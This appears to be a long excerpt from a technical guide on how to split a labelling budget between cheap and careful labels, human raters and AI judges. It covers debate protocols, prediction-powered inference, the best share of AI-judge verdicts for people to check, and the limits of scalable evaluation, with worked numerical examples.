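| Budget | Weak share of labels | Weak share of money | Accuracy, basic method | Accuracy with two examples in the prompt | Accuracy with targeted careful labels |
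|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $65 | 100% | 100% | 70% | 75% | 70% |
| $257 | 90% | about half | 77% | 77% | 79% |
| $1,025 | 30% | about 4% | 82% | 84% | 82% |
| $4,097 | 0% | 0% | 87% | 88% | 87% |

### Why the best mix changes with the budget

With $65, a developer can buy 65 careful labels, which are too few to train the model, or 650 weak ones. Most of the weak labels are right, so training on them moves the model toward correct answers. The model can even become more accurate than its labels, as Burns and colleagues showed in 2023. Mallen and Belrose use the term "quantity-dominant regime" for cases like this, where many weak labels work better than a few careful ones.

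Once the model has learned most of what it can from weak labels, another dollar does more good spent on one careful label than on ten weak ones. In this mixed regime, the best split at $257 was about 1,200 weak labels and 135 careful ones. At $4,097, in the quality-dominant regime, the developer can afford enough careful labels to train the model fully, and adding weak labels doesn't help.

The boundaries between these regimes are blurry. Accuracy varied by one to three percentage points between training runs. At a budget of $1,025, very different splits can apparently do about equally well. The best mix had 30% weak labels under the basic method and 90% with targeting, and both reached 82% accuracy.

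For the targeted version, Mallen and Belrose used uncertainty sampling after the weak stage to choose which questions got careful labels. This raised accuracy from 77% to 79% with a $257 budget, a gain small enough to be chance, and didn't help at larger budgets. Putting two labelled examples in the prompt cost almost nothing and raised accuracy by five percentage points with a $65 budget. Whether those labels were right made little difference, probably because the model mainly used the examples to identify what kind of question it was answering.

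Larger models needed fewer careful labels. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, even 1,024 careful labels did not reliably bring out the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's knowledge, but 256 were enough to bring out most of the 70-billion-parameter version's. GPT-4o mini reached 92% with ten, the fewest that OpenAI's fine-tuning service would accept. The comparison with GPT-4o mini is loose because OpenAI had already trained it to answer questions, while the Llama models were base models. Mallen and Belrose think that, on their tasks, pretraining had already taught the models the answers and the labels only showed them which knowledge to use, which would explain the trend.

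It is much less clear what happens when the model doesn't already know the answer. None of these tests involved long agentic tasks, and judging whether an agent's 2,000-line code change hides a security flaw is very different from choosing a sensible next sentence. The weak labels also came from a small model, whose mistakes may differ from those of hurried people. Mallen and Belrose say they could not study accuracies above 99% because their benchmarks contain too many errors.

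The experiment also leaves out the cost of making the weak labeller, which was trained on 8,000 correct labels. At the experiment's price of $1 per label, those would cost $8,000, nearly twice the largest budget in the table. The experiment therefore fits a developer who can already buy cheap labels better than one who must first pay for correct labels to train a weak labeller.

The running case's $10,000 pays for 2,000 careful labels. That is between the two largest budgets, where nearly all the money went to careful labels. Galatolo and Beloucif's 500 seed labels also lost their advantage between 1,000 and 2,500 direct labels in most cases. The tasks and methods were too different for the similarity to mean much, but both experiments suggest that cheap labels are most useful to a developer who can afford only a few hundred careful ones.

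### Paying for the better labeller only where it matters

Mallen and Belrose bought cheap and careful labels for different questions. A developer could instead get a cheap label for most items and a careful one wherever the cheap labeller is likely to be wrong. Zhang and Chaudhuri (2015), in *Active Learning from Weak and Strong Labelers*, worked out when this is safe. In their example, a medical resident labels images cheaply, a physician labels them well, and the aim is to match the physician.

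One method is to train a second model, a difference classifier, to predict where the resident and the physician disagree, and have the physician label only those images. Zhang and Chaudhuri show that this can leave labeling errors that more data won't fix. Suppose the resident is wrong on 10% of images and the difference classifier misses a tenth of those errors. Then 1% of all images enter the training data with wrong labels, and collecting more images doesn't reduce that share. If those images all show one rare condition, the finished model will misread that condition however much data it is trained on.

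The solution is to treat a missed disagreement as much worse than a false alarm. Among the difference classifiers that keep missed disagreements below a strict limit, the method picks the one that sends the fewest images to the physician. The limit gets tighter as the target error falls.

Meeting a strict limit over all images would take many physician labels, so the method trains the difference classifier only on images where the surviving rules disagree. It draws a random sample of these images and has both the resident and the physician label each one. As the surviving rules come to disagree on fewer images, the method trains a new difference classifier on that smaller set.

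Using the notation of the earlier section on label complexity, the number of physician labels is roughly

$$\theta_s\, d\,\frac{\eta^{2}}{\varepsilon^{2}} \;+\; \theta\, d'\,\frac{\eta}{\varepsilon}$$

As before, η is the best rule's error rate and ε is the accepted excess error. d′ measures the complexity of the difference classifiers, as d does for the main rules. θ counts all the items on which good rules disagree, and θ_s counts only the ones the physician must label. If the resident can be trusted on three-quarters of the disputed images, θ_s is about a quarter of θ, and the first term shrinks by the same factor.

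The second term is the cost of learning where the resident makes mistakes. It becomes a smaller part of the total as the target gets stricter. With η at 25%, lowering ε from five percentage points to one raises η/ε from 5 to 25 and η²/ε² from 25 to 625.

The saving disappears if the cheap labeller is unreliable on the items that remain in dispute. Zhang and Chaudhuri describe a resident who labels clear images correctly but gets borderline ones wrong. The method saves physician labels early on but later sends nearly everything to the physician. This could easily happen with an AI judge and preference labels, because the late rounds are full of near-ties. The method also does poorly if the cheap labeller's mistakes are random, because no classifier can predict them.

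A newer method, *HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), sends each item to a fast language model, a slower reasoning model or a human expert, depending on how uncertain its label is. It sets the two cut-offs so that the overall error rate stays below a chosen limit with high probability, whatever the data look like. On standard benchmarks, this cut the cost of labelling by 78.5%. But the guarantee covers only the average error. If the limit is 5%, all of the allowed mistakes could be confident ones on a single subject, which is the failure Zhang and Chaudhuri warn about.

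Careful labels can also improve the instructions that cheap labellers follow. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, language models used experts' feedback on disputed cases to revise the labelling guide, and the revised guide worked better than one experts had written by hand.

### A second label or a new item?

Another way to get a better label is to ask several people and take the majority verdict. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, give the accuracy of a majority vote among 2N + 1 people who are each right with probability p and make their mistakes independently:

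$$q = \sum_{i=0}^{N} \binom{2N+1}{i}\, p^{\,2N+1-i}\,(1-p)^{i}$$

If three people are each independently right 70% of the time, their majority vote is right 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 78.4%, of the time. The running case's 2,000 labels could cover 2,000 items with one label each, giving 1,400 correct results and 600 wrong ones. With three labels each, they could cover 666 items, with about 522 correct and 144 wrong.

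Suppose the developer is comparing two models whose true accuracies differ by five percentage points. Wrong labels multiply the expected gap on the test by 2q − 1. With single labels, the expected gap is 0.4 × 5, or 2.0 points. With majority votes, it is 0.568 × 5, or 2.8 points, which is 1.42 times as large. But the majority-vote test has a third as many items, so its random error is √3, or 1.73, times as large. Because the error grows more than the gap, single labels are more likely to identify the better model.

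Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, prove that single labels beat a majority vote of any size once the budget is large enough. For small budgets, they calculated the exact probabilities for nearly five billion combinations of settings, and single labels always won. These results contradict a common belief, expressed by Lin, Mausam and Weld (2014) in *To Re(label), or Not To Re(label)*, that relabelling is clearly necessary for test sets.

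Some tests still need more than one label per item. Single labels mislead a developer who wants to know a model's actual accuracy and not just its ranking. If the labels are 70% accurate, a model that is right 90% of the time would appear right only 66% of the time. The developer can correct for this only if they know how accurate the labels are.

Relabelling is also worthwhile when items are expensive, an exception Dorner and Hardt mention. If each item in the running case costs $20 to produce, perhaps because an agent has to work for hours, $10,000 buys 400 items with one label each or 286 with three. The reliability of the comparison depends on (2q − 1)² times the number of items. For labellers who are right 70% of the time, this comes to 64 with single labels and 92 with triple labels. At that accuracy, three labels become the better choice once producing an item costs about as much as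 labelling it once.

Where people disagree, a developer may want to know what share of them object to an answer, and one person's label can't show that. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) simulated tests that compare two models against human ratings. Adding items helped most when the test counted which model won on more items. When the test measured the average distance between a model's ratings and people's, it helped more to add ratings per item, and a test with 1,000 items needed at least 25 raters per item.

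Those numbers may be too low, because each rater's habits affect many items. When *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounted for this, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 on one dataset and from 9 to 20 on another.

### Relabelling for training

For training data, the answer depends on the model being trained. Lin, Mausam and Weld simulated labellers who make random mistakes and compared single labels with majority votes at equal cost. Simple models, such as logistic regression with few features, did best with single labels. They aren't flexible enough to fit individual mistakes, so the mistakes mostly cancel out. Decision trees did better with majority votes because they can memorise a wrong label.

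Relabelling helped most when labellers were right about 65% to 75% of the time. It helped less with worse labellers, because a few votes barely improve on labellers who are close to guessing. As the budget grew, single labels overtook majority votes, at around 60,000 labels when labellers were right 75% of the time and at about 4,000 when they were right 55% of the time.

Dorner and Hardt cite 2021 work by Chen and colleagues, who fine-tuned language models on labels with realistic mistakes and found that single labels on more items worked better than relabelling. The results above might suggest the opposite, since a large language model can memorise labels much more easily than a decision tree. Pretraining may explain the difference, because a model that can already predict the answer fairly well is less likely to learn a mistake that contradicts its prediction.

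A developer can relabel some items and leave others with a single label. *Clean or Annotate* (2021) tested spending most of the budget on single labels, training a model on them, and using the rest of the money to relabel the items that look wrong. This did as well as the alternatives or better at the same cost. *ActiveLab* (2023) tested choosing between relabelling old items and labelling new ones in every round. Relabelling seemed vital once more than 20% of labels were wrong, even with plenty of unlabelled items left. That result comes from one small robot-navigation dataset with simulated labellers, so the 20% figure may not carry over to preference data.

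*Statistical Decision Making for Optimal Budget Allocation in Crowd Labeling* (2014) uses three items to show where the next label should go: one with two yes votes, one with a yes and a no, and one with a single yes. If every level of support was equally likely initially, another vote on the split item raises the chance of reaching the crowd's true majority verdict from 50% to 69%. One more vote on either of the other items gains nothing on average, because it can at most produce a tie. But if we choose each label only by the expected gain from the next vote, we will keep buying votes on items that people really are divided about, as happens with uncertainty sampling.

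If a developer collects several labels per item, training on each label is usually better than training on the majority verdict. A 5–4 vote and a 9–0 vote give the same verdict, but the first shows much more disagreement about the item. *How many labelers do you have?* (2022) shows that under a standard model of choice, with m labels per item, majority voting increases the variance of the estimates by a factor of order √m, or about threefold with nine labels. Majority votes can be safer when that model is wrong, according to other work that Dorner and Hardt review.

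### Buying better judgments with AI help

Developers can also pay for tools that make each person more accurate. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Human-AI Complementarity* on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. Paid online raters judged whether each sentence was accurate. An AI rater with a search engine judged each sentence 50 times, and Jain and colleagues measured its confidence as the share of runs that gave the most common verdict.

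The AI rater was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual people and 80.6% for majority votes of about five or six people. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less, the AI rater was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the human majority. Using people's verdicts on those sentences and the AI rater's on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

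That is a small gain for the money. At $5 a rating, about 1,540 ratings on the 280 sentences would cost $7,700 for a net gain of about 30 correctly rated sentences, or roughly $250 each. Having people rate all 1,918 sentences would have cost over $52,000 and produced a worse result than using the AI rater alone.

Jain and colleagues then gave raters different parts of the AI rater's work. Only the version that showed search results and quoted evidence, without reasoning or a verdict, significantly raised individual accuracy on the 280 sentences, from 69.3% to 73.3%. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did very well when the AI was right but worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly warns that a persuasive explanation may lead raters to defer to the AI every time, which would defeat the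 purpose of asking them.

Majority votes from people who saw the evidence were right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which brought overall accuracy to 91.3%. Some of that improvement may have come from practice, because people from earlier rounds could join this one. In a later round, unaided individuals were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1%. Combining their majority votes with the AI rater's confident verdicts gave 90.3%, almost as good as with assistance. Evidence no longer helped these practised raters, and showing them the AI rater's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. A developer might therefore do nearly as well by keeping the same raters for longer.

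### How few judgments could a debate need?

All these methods still require people to judge whole items. In AI safety via debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue over an answer and a person decides which is right. This is meant to let the person check only the point in dispute.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proves that the number of human judgments needed to check a piece of work need not grow with its length, if people always give the same verdict on the same question. One system writes out every step of its work, another looks for a mistake and names one step, and people judge only that step.

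People do not always give the same verdict, so the theorem also has a version for judgments that vary. In one of the paper's examples, an AI system reviews research on caffeine and learning and has to leave out studies with clear flaws. When it leaves one out, it predicts that three-quarters of people would agree the study is flawed. If its opponent objects, human raters look at the study, and the first system wins if close to three-quarters of them agree that it is flawed.

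The number of judgments now grows with K², where K measures how sensitive the final answer is to small changes in people's verdicts. If the chance of a yes on every question shifts by at most one percentage point, the chance that the final answer is yes must shift by less than K points. Suppose a plan is acceptable only if people approve all 100 of its steps. When approval of each step is nearly certain, a small drop in every step's approval rate lowers the plan's approval rate by about 100 times as much, so K is about 100. K² is then 10,000, far more than the 100 judgments needed to check every step once. The theorem is useful only when K is much smaller than the square root of the number of steps.

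Even a fixed number of judgments can be enormous. The published protocol requires measuring people's rate of agreement to within a fraction of a percentage point. With K equal to 1, the formula gives about 20 million judgments on the disputed step, which would cost $100 million at $5 each. Brown-Cohen and colleagues were proving how the number grows and had no reason to make the constants small, so this is not a forecast, and a developer with $10,000 can't use the theorem to work out how many debates that would pay for.

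The theorem also assumes that both AI systems can predict human judgments accurately, and that a person with enough time could check the whole argument. The honest system must also be able to find the flaw in a dishonest opponent's argument, but the opponent might make the argument so tangled that the flaw can't be found in any reasonable time. If people are consistently wrong about some kind of question, the debate will reach the answer they would have given. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the results extend to judges who make such mistakes.

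Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, counted how many bits of a debate the judge has to read. For a calculation made of s simple logical operations, the judge reads at most log₂ s + 3 bits. With about a million operations, that is 20 bits to locate the alleged mistake and three to check it. The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and the judge never makes a mistake, so 23 bits is not an estimate of human reading time.

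Jain and colleagues tested a simple form of debate, in which raters saw one AI argument that a sentence was accurate and another that it was not. The debate neither misled raters nor made them more accurate, and they did significantly worse than raters who saw only the evidence. This is weak evidence against debate in general, because neither argument included a rebuttal of the other and nobody had trained the AI to debate.

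## How often should people check an AI judge when the aim is to measure a model?

In the earlier spot-check example, 200 human labels corrected a judge's pass rate on 10,000 answers from 80% to 70%. The 200 labels alone also give 70%, but with a standard error of 3.2 percentage points. If the judge's only mistakes in the sample are 20 wrongly passed answers, combining the labels with the judge's verdicts lowers the standard error to about 2.2 points. Matching that with human labels alone would take about 450 labels.

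Statisticians call this method double sampling. A survey takes a cheap measurement on a large sample and an expensive one on part of it. Jerzy Neyman worked out the theory in 1938, according to *Paradigms in Statistical Inference for Finite Populations*. In 1970 Tenenbein applied the idea to a cheap classifier that makes mistakes and an expensive one that doesn't, and calculated how many items each should classify on a fixed budget.

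Skipping the second sample can lead to serious errors. *Adjusting for Misclassification* (2013) reports that a US government survey's count of farms in 2007 differed from that year's census by more than sampling error could explain. Until then, the agency had assumed that its surveys never misclassified a farm as something else.

### The judge's average plus a human correction

The modern form of the method is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and others introduced in 2023. The estimate is the judge's average over all the answers, plus the average correction (the human label minus the judge's) over the checked ones. In the example, that is 80% minus 10 points. Because the correction removes any bias, the estimate is right on average however bad the judge is, though a worse judge makes it less precise.

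*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the variance of the estimate for pass-or-fail labels as the sum of two parts. The judge's average over 10,000 answers contributes 0.8 × 0.2/10,000, or 0.000016. The correction is −1 for a tenth of the checked answers and 0 for the rest, so its variance is 0.09, and averaging over 200 checks reduces that to 0.00045. The standard error is the square root of the total, or 0.022. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the 200 checks, so having the judge grade another 10,000 answers would barely reduce it.

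*Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) derives the best number of checks, starting with a scheme in which people check each answer with the same probability s. Let H be the human label and G the judge's label, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. An unchecked answer adds G to the total, and a checked one adds G + (H − G)/s. Dividing by s scales up each correction to account for the answers nobody checked, much as Beygelzimer and colleagues weight training labels.

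The variance of a single contribution is the average of its square minus the square of its average. The average square is that of G² + 2G(H − G) + (H − G)²/s, and the first two terms add up to H² − (H − G)². Let V be the variance of the human labels and M the judge's mean squared error, the average of (H − G)². For pass-or-fail verdicts, M is just the share of answers on which judge and person disagree. The variance of the estimate from N answers is then

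$$\frac{1}{N}\left(V - M + \frac{M}{s}\right)$$

If people check everything, s is 1, the two M terms cancel, and the variance is V/N, the same as without a judge.

### The best share to check

Each answer costs c_J for the judge's label and, with probability s, another c_H for a human one. A budget B therefore covers B/(c_J + s c_H) answers, and the variance becomes

$$\frac{(c_J + s\,c_H)\left(V - M + M/s\right)}{B}$$

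Checking a larger share makes each answer more informative but leaves money for fewer answers. Multiplied out, the top line has two terms that depend on s. One is s c_H(V − M), which grows as people check more, and the other is c_J M/s, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest where they are equal, at

$$s^{*} = \sqrt{\frac{c_J}{c_H}\cdot\frac{M}{V-M}}$$

In the running case, the judge costs a hundredth as much as a person. If people pass 50% of the answers, V is 0.25, and if the judge agrees with them 90% of the time, M is 0.10. The best share of answers for people to check is √(0.01 × 0.10/0.15), or about 8%. A budget of $1,000 then pays for judging about 2,180 answers and checking about 178 of them, with nearly 90% of the money going to people. The standard error is about 0.025, compared with 0.035 for 200 human labels without a judge. Human labels alone would cost about $1,980 for the same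 precision.

The developer doesn't have to match this share exactly. Checking from 5% to 16% of the answers raises the variance by less than 5%. Checking only 1% raises it by about 60%, which loses most of the judge's advantage.

c_J should include the cost of producing an answer, because the developer pays it whether or not anyone checks the answer. If each answer costs 20 cents to generate, the best share of answers for people to check rises from 8% to 18%. If each costs $20, as in the earlier agent example, people should check every answer. The rule also assumes an unlimited supply of test prompts, and Angelopoulos and colleagues leave limited test sets to future work. With only 500 prompts, judging all the answers costs $25. The remaining $975 pays for people to check 195 of them, or 39%, and the standard error is about 0.029.

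### The square-root law

Because of the square root, the best share for people to check changes more slowly than prices do. If human labels become four times as expensive and the judge's price stays the same, the best share halves.

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, derive the same law for judges that give scores on a scale. They use answers with both a judge score and a careful label to fit a curve that converts one into the other. They then average the converted scores over all the answers. With n judged answers and m careful labels, the variance is roughly σ²_eval/n + σ²_cal/m. The first part comes from having a limited number of answers and the second from uncertainty about the curve. The best ratio is

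$$\frac{m}{n} = \sqrt{\frac{c_J}{c_H}}\cdot\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{cal}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{eval}}}}$$

The rule for s* is the special case where σ²_cal is M and σ²_eval is V − M.

A developer can use this law to check whether a finished evaluation split its money well, because at the best split the careful labels' share of the spending equals the curve's share of the variance. In one of Landesberg and Narayan's examples, the judge scored 1,000 answers, and 50 of them (5%) also got careful labels. Each careful label cost about 16 times as much as a judge score. The careful labels took about 44% of the money, but the curve caused about 90% of the variance. The formula says that about 17% of the answers should have had careful labels. The same money would then have paid for about 490 judged answers and 83 careful labels, and the variance would have been about a quarter lower.

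Landesberg and Narayan chose 5% to save money. The careful labels in this experiment came from GPT-5, so the best share of 17% applies to labels from a stronger AI judge at GPT-5's price, not to human labels. If the same two variances held at the running case's prices, the best share would be about 7%.

Some checking is essential, though. The 95% confidence intervals based on uncorrected judge scores missed the true value in all 50 runs.

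### Getting something from a weaker judge

When agreement falls to 75% and people pass half of the answers, M and V are both 0.25, and the formula for s* divides by zero. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the judge is worth using only if M is below V × c_H/(c_H + c_J), which is 0.2475 here. Above that, the corrections vary about as much as the human labels or more, so the developer should pay only for human labels, because the judge would add to the cost without making the estimate more precise.

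The agreement rate alone isn't enough to decide whether to use an AI judge. If people pass 90% of a model's answers, a judge could reach 90% agreement by passing everything. V is only 0.09 in this case, and a judge with 90% agreement has an M of 0.10, so under the rule it is again better to use people only.

But this version of the method uses the judge's verdicts without adjusting them for its mistakes. Suppose agreement is 75% and the judge's two kinds of mistake are equally common. People then accept 75% of the answers that the judge passes and 25% of those it fails. The developer can count a pass as 0.75 instead of 1 and a fail as 0.25 instead of 0, so that changing a verdict moves the estimate only half as far. M falls to 0.1875 and the best share to check is 17%. A budget of $1,000 then gives the same precision as about $1,190 spent on human labels.

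Tenenbein's formula already includes the best weight. As Erdem (1984), in *Three Phase Sampling for Misclassified Binary Data*, restates it, the variance is

$$V\left(\frac{K}{N} + \frac{1-K}{n}\right)$$

where N is the number of answers judged, n is the number that people check, and K is the square of the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. With 75% agreement the correlation is 0.5 and K is 0.25. The judge accounts for a quarter of the variation, and only the other three-quarters depends on how many answers people check. If the judge's labels were free, N could be as large as the developer liked and the variance would be 0.75V/n. That makes each human label worth a third more than it would be without the judge, which is the most this judge can add.

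The table gives the best shares for judges of different quality at the running case's prices. It assumes that people pass half of the answers and that the judge's two kinds of mistake are equally common. The value columns show how much human labelling alone would cost to match the precision of $1,000 spent on human labels and the judge together.

| Agreement rate | Share to check, verdicts at face value | Value of $1,000 | Share to check, best weight | Value of $1,000 |
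|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | people only | $1,000 | 17% | $1,190 |
| 80% | 20% | $1,130 | 13% | $1,350 |
| 90% | 8% | $1,980 | 7.5% | $2,160 |
| 95% | 5% | $3,470 | 5% | $3,620 |

Weighting helps most when the judge is poor. The developer has to estimate the weight from the checks, so a very small sample will not deliver the full gain. Chen and colleagues show that, with many checks, the best-weighted estimate has the lowest variance any method can guarantee for pass-or-fail labels. Tenenbein's 1970 formula gives the same variance, so later methods cannot reduce it further in the simplest version of the problem.

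### Choosing which answers to check

Checking every answer with the same probability wastes money if the judge is nearly always right about arithmetic and often wrong about legal advice. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore let the probability vary between answers. The best probability is proportional to √u, where u is the judge's expected squared error on that answer. As before, the square root appears because checking an answer with probability s costs s × c_H and leaves a variance of u/s. To keep the estimate unbiased, the developer divides each correction by the probability of checking that answer.

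Suppose the judge is right 98% of the time on one half of the answers and 82% on the other half, for an average of 90%. Its expected squared error is 0.02 on the easier half and 0.18 on the harder half. The error is nine times as large on the harder half, so people should check that half three times as often, which means checking about 11% of the harder half and 3.7% of the easier half. This raises the value of $1,000 from $1,980 to about $2,420. Both figures take the judge's verdicts at face value.

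With weak judges, the formula can give some answers a probability of being checked above one. People should then check every answer above a cut-off in expected error and use the formula for the rest. For example, a judge might be right on 95% of the easier half of answers and 55% of the harder half, an average of 75%. The rule for random checks, with verdicts taken at face value, was to use people only. With targeted checks, people label all of the harder half and about a third of the easier half, and $1,000 is worth about $1,230 spent on people only.

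This weighting is unstable when some answers have a very small chance of being checked, as with Lin, Shi and colleagues' car models. If the developer checks the judge's most confident answers with a 1% chance each, a single mistake found among them moves the estimate by 4.6 percentage points in a sample of 2,180 answers. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that errors in the estimated probabilities do little harm as long as few of those probabilities are much too low. Giving every answer a minimum chance of being checked, like the 10% that Beygelzimer and colleagues used in training, protects against an overconfident judge and uses little of the budget.

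### Results on real data, and the cold start

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested both kinds of checking on comparisons between GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots. The cheap judge was a four-billion-parameter Gemma model that estimated the probability that GPT-4's answer was better. The expensive labels were majority votes over ten verdicts from Gemini 1.5 Flash, not human choices. To reach a typical error of five percentage points, targeted checks needed about 40% of the budget required when using expensive labels alone.

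Random checks at the best rate saved nearly as much as targeted ones, because the judge's estimated uncertainty didn't vary much between comparisons. Targeting helped more when the researchers kept only the comparisons on which the judge was most and least certain, but they acknowledge that they built this dataset to favour targeting.

Another test did use human labels, which recorded whether a system's answers to questions were correct and supported by the document it cited. The AI judge was an older language model with 11 billion parameters. Checking the judge, whether at random or with targeting, gave more precise estimates than human labels alone, but targeting again added little over random checks.

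The results were often much better when the researchers instead set the probabilities using the judge's actual errors, which no developer could know beforehand. So the targeting formula was sound, but the judge's confidence was a poor guide to where it was wrong.

Both methods also have a cold-start problem, because the best share depends on V and M, which the developer doesn't know until people have labelled some items. For the Chatbot Arena result above, Angelopoulos and colleagues took these values from comparisons between other models. This suits a developer who is adding a new model to an existing test. Without such data, they had people or the expensive judge label the first 200 items and used the results to set the probabilities for the rest. The gains were consistent but smaller. In the running case, 200 human labels cost $1,000, a tenth of the budget, although they also count towards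 the final estimate.

Random checks should need a much smaller pilot than targeted checks, because a rough estimate of M is enough. If M is really 0.10 but the pilot estimate is 0.20, the developer checks 20% of the answers instead of 8%, and the variance is only about 8% higher than at the best checking rate. Targeting needs an estimate of the judge's error on each kind of answer, which takes far more labels. A developer with a new judge and no earlier data should probably start with random checks.

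### Splitting checks between correct and incorrect answers

There is an older way to correct a judge's pass rate, which uses its two error rates separately. Sensitivity, q₁, is the share of correct answers that the judge passes, and specificity, q₀, is the share of incorrect answers that it fails. Here people's verdicts define what is correct. If the judge passes a share p of all answers, the true share of correct ones is

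$$\frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Suppose q₁ is 90%, q₀ is 70%, and the judge passes 80% of a model's answers. The formula gives 0.5/0.6, or 83%.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work out how to divide the human labels between the two kinds of answer. For an accurate judge, the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of correct ones should be about

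$$\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)\sqrt{\frac{1-q_0}{1-q_1}}$$

They suggest estimating the error rates from a pilot of ten answers of each kind. In the example, the ratio is 0.25 × √3, or about 0.43, so 200 labels should cover about 60 incorrect answers and 140 correct ones. If the judge has graded a very large test set, the standard error is then about 3.9 percentage points, compared with 4.4 for an equal split.

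Nobody knows which answers people will call incorrect until people have labelled them, so a developer can choose the split only when the answers already have labels or there is some other sign of which are wrong. A random sample of 200 would contain about 33 incorrect answers and 167 correct ones, and its standard error would also be about 3.9 points. In this example, the rule is better than choosing equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers but no better than sampling at random.

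With a random sample, the developer would also do better without this correction. An estimate from the 200 human labels alone has a standard error of 2.6 points, and prediction-powered inference with the best weighting lowers it to 2.2. The older formula does worse because it uses the human labels only to estimate the judge's error rates, and makes no use of the fact that 167 of the 200 answers were correct. Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference has a lower variance than the older formula even when it takes the judge's verdicts at face value.

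Lee and colleagues prefer the older correction because it still works when the share of correct answers differs between the checked answers and the test set. In their simulations, they varied that share from 25% to 75% among the checked answers and kept it at 50% in the test set. The older correction remained unbiased, while prediction-powered inference did not. With the older correction, a developer could check the judge once and reuse the results for every new model, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same.

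### Does each model need its own checks?

An AI judge's error rates can differ between the models it grades. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had AI judges grade two models' answers to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Each judge can be scored by its sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is zero for a judge that passes answers at random. One judge, Mistral Large, scored 0.38 on answers from a Qwen model and 0.09 on answers from a Gemma model.

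The older formula divides by that number, so when it is small, a slight mismatch in the error rates causes a large error in the result. Fiedler found a case where using one model's checks for both models gave a confident estimate that the better model was worse. Prediction-powered inference performed well in Fiedler's simulations, but each model had its own checks in those simulations.

Sharing checks across models would save many careful labels if one conversion curve worked for all of them. Landesberg and Narayan show that the best number of careful labels per prompt would then grow with the square root of the number of models. With five models, it rises from 17% to 38%, but the 38% covers all five, while separate curves would need 17% for each. They recommend testing whether the curve carries over by collecting 50 to 200 careful labels on each new model's answers, which would cost $250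 to $1,000 at $5 each. In their chatbot experiment, the curve carried over to three other models but overrated a deliberately unhelpful one by 31 points out of 100. In a test on programming problems, GPT-4o-mini was both the judge and one of the models under test, and the curve overestimated GPT-4o-mini's pass rate by 6.5 points.

Comparing models also takes more labels than measuring one. Suppose two models have pass rates near 50% that differ by five percentage points, and the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With separate samples for the two models and only human labels, this costs about $15,700, more than the whole budget in the running case. It costs about $7,900 if the developer uses a judge that agrees with people 90% of the time and has people check a random 8% of each model's answers.

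Public leaderboards have to tell many more models apart. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites an October 2026 snapshot of Arena's mathematics ranking in which the top model's true rank could have been anywhere from 1 to 29. Such sites often use earlier votes to choose which models to compare next. Sargent and colleagues extend prediction-powered inference to this case by dividing each human correction by the probability that the site would pick that pair of models. In their synthetic tests, this cut the cost of an evaluation by up to 53% without losing precision. A better judge lets the site pick fewer of its human comparisons at random, but the paper proves that the random share can't fall to zero while the judge is imperfect.

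## When does an AI judge stop saving human labels?

Cheap AI labels remove only part of the uncertainty in a corrected estimate. In Tenenbein's formula, a judge can remove at most a share K of the variance, where K is the squared correlation between its verdicts and people's. The label-saving factor is how many times more human labels a developer would need to reach the same precision without the judge, and it can be at most

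$$\frac{1}{1-K}$$

A K of 0.9 allows a factor of ten, however many answers the judge grades.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, proved that no unbiased method can beat the limit if people pass or fail randomly chosen answers and the method uses only their verdicts and the judge's. They also showed that the limit is low for the newest models. If the judge agrees with people on at least half of the answers, but no more often than the evaluated model answers correctly, then K is at most 0.5 and the factor is at most two. The running case's 2,000 human labels would then be equivalent to at most 4,000.

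### Where the factor of two comes from

Suppose people would pass 900 of a model's 1,000 answers, and the judge disagrees with them on 100. The judge is most useful if all 100 mistakes are good answers that it fails. It then passes 800 answers, all good, and fails 200, half of them good and half bad. The variance is zero among the answers it passes and 0.25 among those it fails. The failed answers are a fifth of the total, so the remaining variance is 0.05. The human labels started with a variance of 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09, so the judge reduces the variance by a factor of 0.09/0.05, or 1.8.

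The same calculation works for any model score b. If the judge's agreement rate is also b, it fails a share 2(1 − b) of the answers, half of which are correct. The original variance is b(1 − b) and the remaining variance is (1 − b)/2, so the factor is 2b, which approaches two only as the model approaches a perfect score. The full proof shows that the factor also never exceeds two when the judge's mistakes are distributed differently or when the model scores above the judge's agreement rate.

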